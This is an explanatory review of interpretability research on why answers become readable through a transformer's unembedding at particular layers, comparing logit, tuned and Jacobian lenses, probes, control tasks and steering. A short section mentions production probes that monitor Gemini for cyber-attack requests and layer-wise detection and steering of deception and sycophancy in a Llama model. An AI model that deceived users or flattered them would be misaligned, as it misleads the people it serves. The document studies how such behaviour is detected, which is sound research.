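# Why concept information becomes aligned with a transformer's output at a particular layer, and which methods can explain it

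## The question, and what would count as an answer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one by passing a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Researchers can examine these numbers at any layer. Often they find that a suitable classifier can extract the information behind the answer at a layer where the model's own output step would get nothing from it. Some layers later, the output step would produce the right word. Why does this change happen at a particular layer, and which research methods can explain it?

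Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured a typical case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. The model had to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," with the next word, "Thursday". Billa trained a small network to correct the numbers at each layer before they went into the output step. With this correction, the output step produced the right word for more than half of the prompts as early as layer 1. Without it, fewer than one in ten prompts gave the right word before layer 19.

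### From tokens to a prediction

The models in question are decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe them by way of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every component of the network adds its output. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a row of numbers that the model looks up in a table (2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B). Call it h_0. Each layer l then has a block that reads the vector and adds something to it:

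h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

The block first applies attention, which consists of several heads. At a given position, each head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. It passes the sum through its own matrices and adds the result to the stream. No other part of the network moves information between positions. (The equation doesn't show that block_l also has access to the vectors at earlier positions.) The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result. The resulting numbers, called neuron activations, set how much of each neuron's fixed output vector goes into the stream.

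After the last layer, L, comes the output step:

logits = W_U · Norm(h_L)

Norm brings the vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. Both then multiply each number by a learned factor. W_U, the unembedding, is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, about 256,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's logit, or raw score, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

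Each head and feed-forward part adds its output to the stream, so h_L is the embedding plus all of those outputs. If we treat the scale in Norm as a constant, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. The stream vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so we can apply the final Norm and W_U to it at intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens.

There is no reason to expect such an early reading to give the right answer. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding with its row in W_U, in several models that learn the two matrices separately, and found the pairs largely orthogonal. In models that use one matrix for both, the initial vector points toward the token just read, which is rarely the correct next token. In both cases, later layers have to put the answer into the output directions.

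W_U is the same at every depth, so if the logit lens fails at layer 18 and works at layer 19, the difference lies in what block 19 added. Identifying that block is a very small part of an explanation. A block contains several heads and thousands of neurons, and what they write depends on the output of lower blocks. The layer number also doesn't explain why the same change didn't happen at layer 12.

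### Three senses of "present at a layer"

A toy model with two dimensions is enough to show how a layer can hold information perfectly while the unembedding gets nothing from it. Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are" and not "is". Shrink the residual stream to two numbers, (x, y), and the vocabulary to those two verbs. Let the row of W_U for "are" be (1, 0) and the row for "is" be (−1, 0). The model picks whichever verb has the larger logit, so only the gap matters:

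logit(are) − logit(is) = (x, y) · (2, 0) = 2x

The gap does not depend on y. RMSNorm would divide x and y by the same positive number, which cannot change the sign of the gap. Suppose that at some layer y records whether the subject is plural, as +2 or −2, while x records something unrelated. The next block reads y and adds (y, 0) to the stream.

| Subject | Vector before the block | Gap before | Vector after the block | Gap after |
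| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plural | (0.5, 2) | +1, "are" | (2.5, 2) | +5, "are" |
| plural | (−0.5, 2) | −1, "is" (wrong) | (1.5, 2) | +3, "are" |
| singular | (0.5, −2) | +1, "are" (wrong) | (−1.5, −2) | −3, "is" |
| singular | (−0.5, −2) | −1, "is" | (−2.5, −2) | −5, "is" |

Before the block, the unembedding is right on two of the four prompts, which is chance, while a classifier that checks only the sign of y is right on all four. After the block, the unembedding is also right on all four. The classifier's accuracy is unchanged because the block only copied existing information about the subject into the one direction that affects the choice.

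Information is *decodable* at a layer if a trained classifier, called a probe, can recover it from that layer's activations. It is *output-aligned* if applying the unembedding at that layer would already turn it into the right token. In the toy model, number is decodable throughout but output-aligned only after the block.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a real model. It studies subject–verb agreement in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. After 512 training steps, a probe on the final layer was close to its ceiling at telling singular subjects from plural ones, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. As with the toy model, the paper's explanation is that a probe learns its own direction, whereas the model can use only the difference between the two verbs' rows in W_U. The paper compares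 the final layer at different points in training, when changes in either the vector or W_U can close the gap. Across the layers of a finished model, only the vector can change, because W_U is fixed.

The toy block writes something new and leaves y where it was, but a network might instead rotate the whole vector until the old content points at the right token. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) tested this by fitting the best rotation from the state before the answer appears to the state after. The fit was poor (R² = 0.38), and most of the later state was orthogonal to any rotation of the earlier one, so the answer there was new content, as in the toy block.

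Neither property shows that the model relies on the information. Information is *causally used* at a layer if changing only that information there would change the output. In another version of the toy model, the block ignores y. Instead, an attention head reads the subject's number from the position of the word "keys" and writes (2, 0) or (−2, 0). Every entry in the table stays the same, but y is no longer causally used, because setting it to zero before the block would not change any later gap.

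*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result in two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. In harder versions of the task, a probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream (its estimates correlated at 0.67 with the true depth), but deleting the directions that carried depth did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Interventions on the attention queries and keys indicated that the decodable geometry helps attention find the partner, so the depth information is not entirely idle.

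Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little concept information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. At some middle-layer positions, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations with those from another image flipped the prediction. At the final layer, probes recovered the count very accurately from object positions, although these positions had no further effect on the prediction. Because of findings like these, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses.

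### What "why" can mean

Someone who asks why the answer becomes output-aligned at layer 19 may want to know which components wrote it there. That calls for a mechanism, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines by its parts, their causal interactions and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. A proposed mechanism can be tested by altering a part and checking whether the alignment disappears. The layer number is a poor guide to which parts are responsible. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) found a late crossover, at which a competing answer overtakes the correct one, in all sixteen models it examined on code-reasoning problems. Attention was mostly responsible in the base versions of Qwen2.5, while feed-forward blocks were mostly responsible in the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models that gave reliable readings.

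A different question is why this prompt needs that many layers. Blocks run in order, and each can use only what lower blocks have already written. If a prompt requires the model to look up one fact and then look up something about the result, the second lookup can't happen in a lower block than the first. An answer would therefore set out a chain of dependent steps and show that no step could start sooner. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa found that the logit lens first passed 10% accuracy at layer 17 for analogies, 18 for word changes such as opposites, 19 for sequences, 21 for arithmetic and 22 for geography. The weights were the same in all five cases, so an explanation has to involve some difference between the prompts. That difference is hard to identify from intuitions about difficulty, since the answer to "hot is to cold as big is to" appeared five layers before the answer to "Paris is the capital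 of".

"Needs" is a strong word, though, because a model that writes its answer at layer 19 may have had everything it required at layer 12. Explaining any such delay means answering the last of the three questions, why training placed the step where it did. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?", and argue that most work on the internals of models describes the computation without explaining how it arose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives much the same account of the field. Sharkey and colleagues likewise distinguish knowing the mechanisms of a fixed model from knowing how they change as it learns.

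An explanation of this kind would identify a feature of the data, objective, architecture or optimiser and predict that changing it would change the layer. The natural test is to retrain the model with only that feature changed. He et al. did this with small models (31 million parameters) that differed only in how fast W_U learned. The models' outputs caught up with their probes by step 2,048 of training when W_U learned at a quarter of the normal rate, and by step 1,024 when it learned at the normal rate or four times that. This is causal evidence that W_U's learning rate affects when the outputs catch up, but He et al. did not measure whether it affects the layer at which alignment occurs.

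Other proposals address why late alignment is useful. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, keeping concepts away from the output directions lets attention combine information from several tokens without averaging their predictions together. If that is right, it explains why alignment should wait until attention has combined the information, but it alone would not explain why alignment occurs at layer 19 rather than layer 21.

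Biologists divide "why" questions in a similar way. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, proposed four questions to ask of any behaviour, among them what mechanism causes it, how it develops in the individual and what function it has. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these questions to AI and notes that mechanism is already the standard focus. The question about depth does not clearly fit under mechanism, development or function. It arises because a transformer has a fixed number of steps in which to finish each prediction.

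Locating the layer doesn't answer any of these questions by itself, but it narrows the search for components and provides a number that a theory of depth or of training would have to reproduce. Steering, swapping activations between runs, removing parts, tracing circuits and retraining provide further evidence, but each helps more with some questions than with others. For example, an experiment that proves which head wrote the answer may not help explain why that head is at that layer. We should therefore assess how well each method answers each question.

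### Why the layer matters in practice

Engineers already choose layers based on such measurements. Google runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which trained probes to detect cyber-attack requests from a single layer in the middle of the network. Such a monitor can work with information that is merely decodable. Steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to change what the model does, also requires later computation to respond to the addition.

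The layer where a behaviour is easiest to detect is often not the layer where steering works best. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. Detection worked best at layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering worked best at layers 11 to 15 for deception and at layers 6 to 10 for the other two, roughly ten layers earlier than detection.

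Billa's results on factual prompts suggest the opposite. Adding a "Paris" direction to Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but the same intervention at layer 13, the conventional middle choice, did nothing. Probes would not have helped choose the layer, because they scored above 93% at every layer. The two studies used different models, concepts and measures of success, so they do not directly contradict each other. But an engineer with a new concept has to decide whether to steer early or late, and without knowing what makes information output-aligned in each case, they can do little except try every layer again.

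## Reading layers through the model's own output matrix

The logit lens makes it easier to try every layer because it applies the model's own output step to each one, so a single run ranks the full vocabulary at every depth. These rankings are hard to interpret because training adapted W_U to the vectors that leave the last layer. A wrong word at layer 12 may mean that the network has not computed the answer yet, or only that the answer is not output-aligned.

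### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, later set out what it assumes. Write F_k for the update that block k adds to the stream. For any layer l, the model's real output is then

logits = W_U · Norm(h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L)

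The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U · Norm(h_l)

The reading at layer l is the output the model would give if every later block added nothing. At the last layer, no later blocks remain, so the reading equals the model's actual output.

In GPT-2 the readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction, but other models give worse results. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, found that Gemma-2-2B's readings on Wikipedia text also start close to the current token and shift to the next one at around layer 17.

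The logit lens can fail even when the right information already lies along an output direction, because later blocks may add nearly the same vector on every prompt. In the toy model with two verbs, W_U gives "are" the higher logit when the number x is positive and "is" the higher logit when it is negative. Suppose that at layer l, x is −1 for plural subjects and −5 for singular ones, and that later blocks always add 3. The final values are 2 and −2, so the model predicts the correct verb in both cases. The logit lens leaves out the 3 and therefore predicts "is" every time. Its accuracy is at chance, although x already separates plural from singular subjects perfectly.

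Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias in real models by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). For comparison, the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

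The directions also change across layers. The same paper compared the covariance of the stream's dimensions at different layers and found that it was less similar the further apart two layers were. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, the one W_U fits.

### The tuned lens

To correct for both problems, Belrose and colleagues learned one adjustment per layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

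The vector b_l stands in for whatever the later blocks add on average, like the missing 3 in the toy example. The square matrix A_l rotates and rescales the stream so that directions at layer l line up with those that W_U expects. (Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant is an affine map.)

They froze the model, ran ordinary text through it and adjusted A_l and b_l until the lens's probabilities came as close as possible to those from the model's last layer. Each A_l started as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, so training began from the logit lens. A readout trained on the true next word instead can learn to give answers that the model never gives.

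The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better, but it might have done so with information that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output. They then deleted each direction from the model itself, by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. So the lens relies on information that the model also uses. However, the model might use that information only as input to further computation in later blocks, in which case the lens produces a prediction that the model has not yet made.

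*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, provides some evidence of this. It reports that on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and only in the last few layers to "edly", the token that came next. Training a lens to match the output pushes its readings at every layer towards "edly".

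The paper got these readings with its own method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces A_l with a matrix J_l that needs no fitting to the output. J_l is the average effect that a small change in h_l has on the last layer's vectors, at the same position and at later ones, over a thousand texts. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity, meaning that changes pass through the later blocks unaltered. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if activations were Gaussian, J_l would equal the best linear map from layer l to the average of those final vectors. Real activations are not Gaussian, and in Qwen3-8B the errors grew with a layer's distance from the output. The Jacobian lens can also do worse than the logit lens. In the forum post *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, its best configuration gave median ranks of around 400, roughly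 a hundred times worse.

### Five kinds of answer in Gemma-2-2B

Billa turned the logit lens into an accuracy score, mainly to predict which layers are good for steering. The score, A_lin(l), is the share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer l ranks the correct token above all of the roughly 256,000 others. Each prompt must have a known answer that is a single token.

A second score, A_mlp(l), allows a correction first. A small network f reads the vector and adds something to it:

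ĥ_l = h_l + f(h_l)

Applying the usual Norm and W_U to ĥ_l then gives a ranking of the vocabulary. The network f has one hidden layer of 512 units and about 2.4 million weights. Billa trained a separate copy for each layer on 80% of the prompts, with the correct answers as targets, and used the difference A_mlp − A_lin to measure how much of the answer is present but not output-aligned.

The arithmetic prompts are sums, differences and products such as "2 + 5 =". Below layer 18, A_lin is zero throughout.

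| Layer | A_lin | A_mlp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 |
| 19 | 0.000 | 0.868 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 |

Of the 831 prompts, the logit lens got about 3 right at layer 20, 219 at layer 21 and 570 at layer 23. A_mlp barely changed over the same layers. Blocks 21 to 23 therefore made the answer decodable through W_U without making it easier for the trained network to recover.

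The last row of the table gives an A_lin of 0.573 at layer 25. This is the final layer (the count starts at 0), so the value should equal the model's own accuracy, which was 0.657. Billa saw drops at the last layer in other models too, and attributes them to a normalisation mismatch in Qwen and Pythia and to an unusual final representation in Gemma. Neither explanation fits the definition of the logit lens, since the model itself applies the final normalisation to this layer's output. Perhaps the software returned a vector that was already normalised and the lens normalised it again, which would not affect the readings at layers 18 to 24.

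To compare the families, Billa counted the layers between the point where A_mlp first passes 0.5 and the point where A_lin first passes 0.1.

| Family | Prompts | Model's own accuracy | Best A_lin | Best A_mlp | A_mlp passes 0.5 | A_lin passes 0.1 | Layers between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences | 433 | 0.778 | 0.711 | 0.954 | layer 1 | layer 19 | 18 |
| Geography | 564 | 0.601 | 0.280 | 1.000 | layer 7 | layer 22 | 15 |
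| Arithmetic | 831 | 0.657 | 0.686 | 0.904 | layer 11 | layer 21 | 10 |
| Word changes | 506 | 0.623 | 0.512 | 0.647 | layer 19 | layer 18 | −1 |
| Analogies | 348 | 0.716 | 0.451 | 0.629 | layer 20 | layer 17 | −3 |

The negative numbers depend on the unequal thresholds, which weakens Billa's suggestion that they mark concepts "natively aligned" with the unembedding. The network f can output zero, which gives back the logit lens, so a well-trained f should never do worse than the lens at the same layer. With a threshold of 0.5 for both scores, analogies and geography would have no emergence layer, because their A_lin never gets that high. The figure of 0.280 for geography also comes from the suspect final layer.

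The late rise seen in Gemma also occurs in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where Billa found that A_lin stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers and then climbed steeply. In Llama, A_lin for arithmetic reached 0.995 at layer 29 of 32. Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, two language models that do not use standard attention, had similar curves on every family except arithmetic, which neither model could do. An explanation of late alignment that relies on details of standard attention would therefore not cover these two models.

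### Whether the gap shows nonlinear encoding

Billa interprets the gap as "genuine nonlinear encoding", meaning that the residual stream contains the answer in a form that W_U can use only after a nonlinear step. This follows only if f extracts answers already in the stream rather than computing them.

The geography results give the clearest reason for doubt. With the correction, the output step got every prompt right, while Gemma got only 60.1% right. On the other 39.9%, f led to correct answers that Gemma did not give. It may have recovered facts that were stored in the model but missing from its answers. It may also have learned the facts from its training prompts, which would not be difficult because many prompts shared an answer (56 of the 564 had "Spanish"). Across the table, A_mlp was 18, 25 and 40 percentage points above the model's own accuracy in the three families with a positive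 gap. In the two families without one, it was 2 points above and 9 points below. The gap could therefore reflect how easily a small network can learn each task.

Arithmetic shows how little a readout needs. Suppose that at the equals sign the stream holds two numbers, a and b, which attention has copied from the prompt, and that no component has added them. Let a readout give each possible answer s the score

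2s(a + b) − s²

For 2 and 5, the answer 6 scores 48, 7 scores 49 and 8 scores 48. The score always peaks at the correct sum because it equals (a + b)² − (s − a − b)². For any given s, this is a multiple of a plus a multiple of b plus a constant, so in principle even an affine correction followed by W_U could produce it. The addition would then happen in the readout rather than in the network. A correction with 2.4 million weights could do this and much more.

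A similar shortcut may explain the 18 layers in the sequence family. The prompt "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," ends in a comma, and attention in the first blocks can copy "Wednesday" to that position. The trained network then only has to learn that Thursday follows Wednesday.

Part of the gap is also linear. Billa trained a tuned lens for Gemma, and at layer 22 it raised accuracy on geography from 0.260 to 0.698. The affine correction closed at least 59% of the gap at that layer, since even an A_mlp of 1.000 would make the gap only 0.740. The corrected accuracy is also higher than the model's own, so little of what the model later answered seems to need a nonlinear code at that depth. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a comparable gain. Reading the middle layers with the plain unembedding gave an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08, and one learned affine map per layer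 raised it to 0.30 to 0.36. In a completion that the paper traced through the network, the relevant components became readable about six layers earlier.

Billa points out that tuned lenses moved emergence only two to five layers earlier, which leaves most of the gap for sequences and geography and at least half of it for arithmetic. But a tuned lens applies a single map per layer to all text, and these maps were trained on web pages. A map fitted only to day and month sequences might close more of the gap. A fair comparison would use an affine correction trained on the same prompts and answers as f.

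The closest thing to it in the paper is the linear classifier that scored above 93% at every layer. But the classifier seems to have had an easier task, telling prompts with one particular answer from all the rest. In the sequence family that answer was "November", which was correct for only 10 prompts, so a classifier that always predicted "not November" would score about 98%. A solid result would count against nonlinear encoding, because it would mean that a linear boundary separates the answers from the first layer.

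A deeper difficulty is that a nonlinear correction can succeed whether layer l holds the answer in a nonlinear code or holds only the ingredients of the answer, which the remaining blocks combine nonlinearly. Yan and colleagues define an error that remains after the best possible affine map from layer l to the later outputs, and it would be large in both cases. Billa's measurements show that, in three of the families, a small network can get the answer from the stream many layers before W_U can, but the network may be computing the answer rather than decoding one the stream already holds.

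### Readings on ordinary text

Questions with one correct word are a small part of what language models process. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models processed Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They tracked which token the lens ranked first at each layer and how common that token was.

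Readings from early layers were mostly very common words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens on more than 75% of prompts, compared with about 33% for the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early choices had changed by the final layer, and when the first layer's top-ranked token was outside the thousand most common, it was almost always replaced. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as context accumulates.

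A tuned lens would produce common words even if a layer contained no information about the next token. Training would then push the lens to output the average of the model's final distributions for every prompt, because no other fixed output has a lower average KL divergence. A very common token such as "the" has the highest probability in that average. So an early reading of "the" could reflect either the model's prediction at that layer or the lens's default output.

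Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for this. In the first, the lens's average probability for each token matched the final layer's, but a lens that defaulted to the average would also match. The second was more informative. They retrained the lens with the contribution of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common reading in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. They also argue that a fault in the lens would affect all layers equally, but a default would show up only in layers that give the lens little information to use.

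*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) offers some independent support. It fitted linear maps to many activations and found that the first layer sharply rotates the residual stream away from the input tokens and towards next-token predictions. So early layers do seem to contain crude predictions, although these depend on the current token and not only on overall frequency.

The uncertainty about early readings also affects another result. In both of the 32-layer models tested, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", the lens first ranked it top at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. A lens that defaulted to "the" would get many determiners right early without any information about the prompt, so the figure of layer 5 may be too low. It is more certain that content words arrive late, because no default could produce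 so many different words.

Gupta and colleagues compared factual answers of different lengths, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty. One-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both models. Once that token was in the text, the rest appeared at earlier layers. In Pythia, the three tokens of a three-token answer appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is harder because the model has to anticipate the others. That may be true, but these averages cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers.

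On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks in the first half of Pythia-6.9B, and their order kept changing in the second half. Gupta and colleagues also support this division with an experiment that swaps activations between runs. The residual stream can evidently align with the answer options well before it aligns with the correct one.

### From a layer number to an explanation

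How much the choice of lens matters depends on the model. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found the same three phases with the logit lens and the tuned lens in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points per layer at first, then by 5 to 6 points per layer at layers 7 to 9, before a distinct final stage. In Gemma, the two lenses disagree by several layers. An emergence layer therefore depends on the model, the prompts and the readout.

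The logit lens helps show what changed between layers because it needs no training of its own and applies the same readout at every layer. When A_lin for arithmetic rises between layers 20 and 23, the cause must therefore be what those blocks added to the residual stream. But the change may have begun earlier, since A_lin counts a token only when it ranks first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a twelve-layer model continuing the pattern A B C A B, in which the token C enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the last layer, so A_lin would be zero until then.

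The curve also does not identify the heads or neurons responsible. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calls lenses "observational decoders" that need to be used alongside causal methods. The forum post *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find a network's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group.

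Lenses have produced one suggestive result about why an answer settles at a particular layer. For each question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia-12B's top-ranked answer stopped changing. They compared this with the point in training after which the model's answer stopped changing, using 143 saved snapshots of the model. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two was positive on all eleven multiple-choice tasks, ranging from 0.156 to 0.660. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

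If the tuned lens is the better guide here, questions that the model learned to answer late in training also tend to be the ones whose answers settle in late layers. Learning something late might push the computation into later layers, or both delays might come from the question itself, because it is rare in the training data or needs more steps. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to retrain the model with the late-learned material made more common and see whether the answers settle earlier.

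## Reading layers with trained classifiers and separation measures

A lens ranks vocabulary tokens, so it is of little use for a concept that no single token expresses, such as whether a source sounds credible. For such concepts, researchers run sentences with and without the property through the model and measure how well each layer's activations separate the two groups. This measurement does not use W_U. It can show where a concept becomes decodable, but it is less clear how it relates to output alignment.

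### Best layers and concept depth

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. For a vector h from layer l it computes

p(concept | h) = σ(w_l · h + b_l)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher freezes the model, adjusts w_l and b_l to fit the labels of some training sentences, and measures accuracy on new ones. Doing this at every layer gives a layer curve. A simpler method needs no fitting. It subtracts the average vector of one group from that of the other:

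D_l = mean(h_l with the concept) − mean(h_l without it)

Dividing D_l by its length gives the difference-of-means direction. Unlike a probe, this direction doesn't account for how much sentences within a group vary. With either method, the "best layer" is the one where the groups are easiest to tell apart.

An early and influential use of such curves was on BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a series of probes, each with access to layer l and all the layers below it. Let Δ_l be the gain in score from adding layer l. The expected layer for a task is then the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

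expected layer = Σ l·Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software performed these steps in much the same order. A second measure, the weights a probe learned to give each layer when it could use all of them, produced a similar order. However, these weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, whereas most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

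The order also held only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city. They changed the label to organisation (the team) only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, extended the idea to nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and nine yes-or-no datasets. They marked each curve's "jumping point", the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and its "converging point", where accuracy levels off. Their formula defines the converging point as the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%, which is the final layer on any curve that ends flat. They report early converging points, which suggests that they used the start of the plateau instead. Probes separated true from false statements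 about cities almost perfectly after a few layers. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, accuracy never settled above 0.7.

Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire complex concepts in deeper layers, but their evidence is partly circular because they class a dataset as easy or complex partly by the shape of its probe curve. They also measured difficulty separately, as the average accuracy of three chat models that answered the same questions directly. By that measure, CommonClaim (0.65) and Sarcasm (0.66), which they class as easy, are harder than StrategyQA (0.70) and Counterfact (0.71), which they class as complex.

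### Control tasks

A probe may also do well because it has learned the task from its training examples, with little help from the model. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

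They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a pre-transformer language model with two main layers, and on a version that kept ELMo's learned word vectors but was otherwise untrained.

| Representation | Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
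| ELMo layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained version | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Accuracy on the real task hardly varies, even when the layers have learned nothing. The probe with a hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one, but it can also memorise almost any labelling. Billa's correction network also has a hidden layer, and a control task could test whether it memorised the day and month sequences. The task would give each word a fixed random successor, so that "March" might always follow "Wednesday", and the network would train on those answers. If it did as well at layer 1 as with the true successors, memorisation could explain its success at that layer.

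The best layer also depends on the measure. In ELMo, part-of-speech probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity. Layer 2 is more selective only because accuracy on the control task fell by 6.0 points from layer 1, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.6. Selectivity can therefore rise from one layer to the next because words become harder to identify.

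*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found, in another setting, that control accuracy depends on the representation and not only on the probe, since it dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language, because the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. That may be reasonable for a single layer, but it does not justify ranking layers by selectivity.

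### Why probes succeed at almost any layer

High-dimensional activations make it easy for a linear probe to fit its training labels. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 points in general position in every possible way. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used 250 pairs of sentences per concept, or 500 sentences, in models with 512 to 5,120 dimensions. A linear probe trained on all 500 could fit any labels, including random ones.

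A probe fitted to random labels scores at chance on new sentences, so testing on new sentences catches this kind of fitting, but it does not catch a probe that adds up many weak cues. Suppose the two groups differ in 400 independent directions, by a fifth of a standard deviation in each. The best classifier using one direction is right 54% of the time. With all 400 directions combined, the gap is √400 × 0.2 = 4 standard deviations, and the best classifier is right 98% of the time. Sentences about a concept tend to use different words from other sentences, and the residual stream carries traces of those words from the first layer. A probe can therefore score highly before the model has done anything with the concept.

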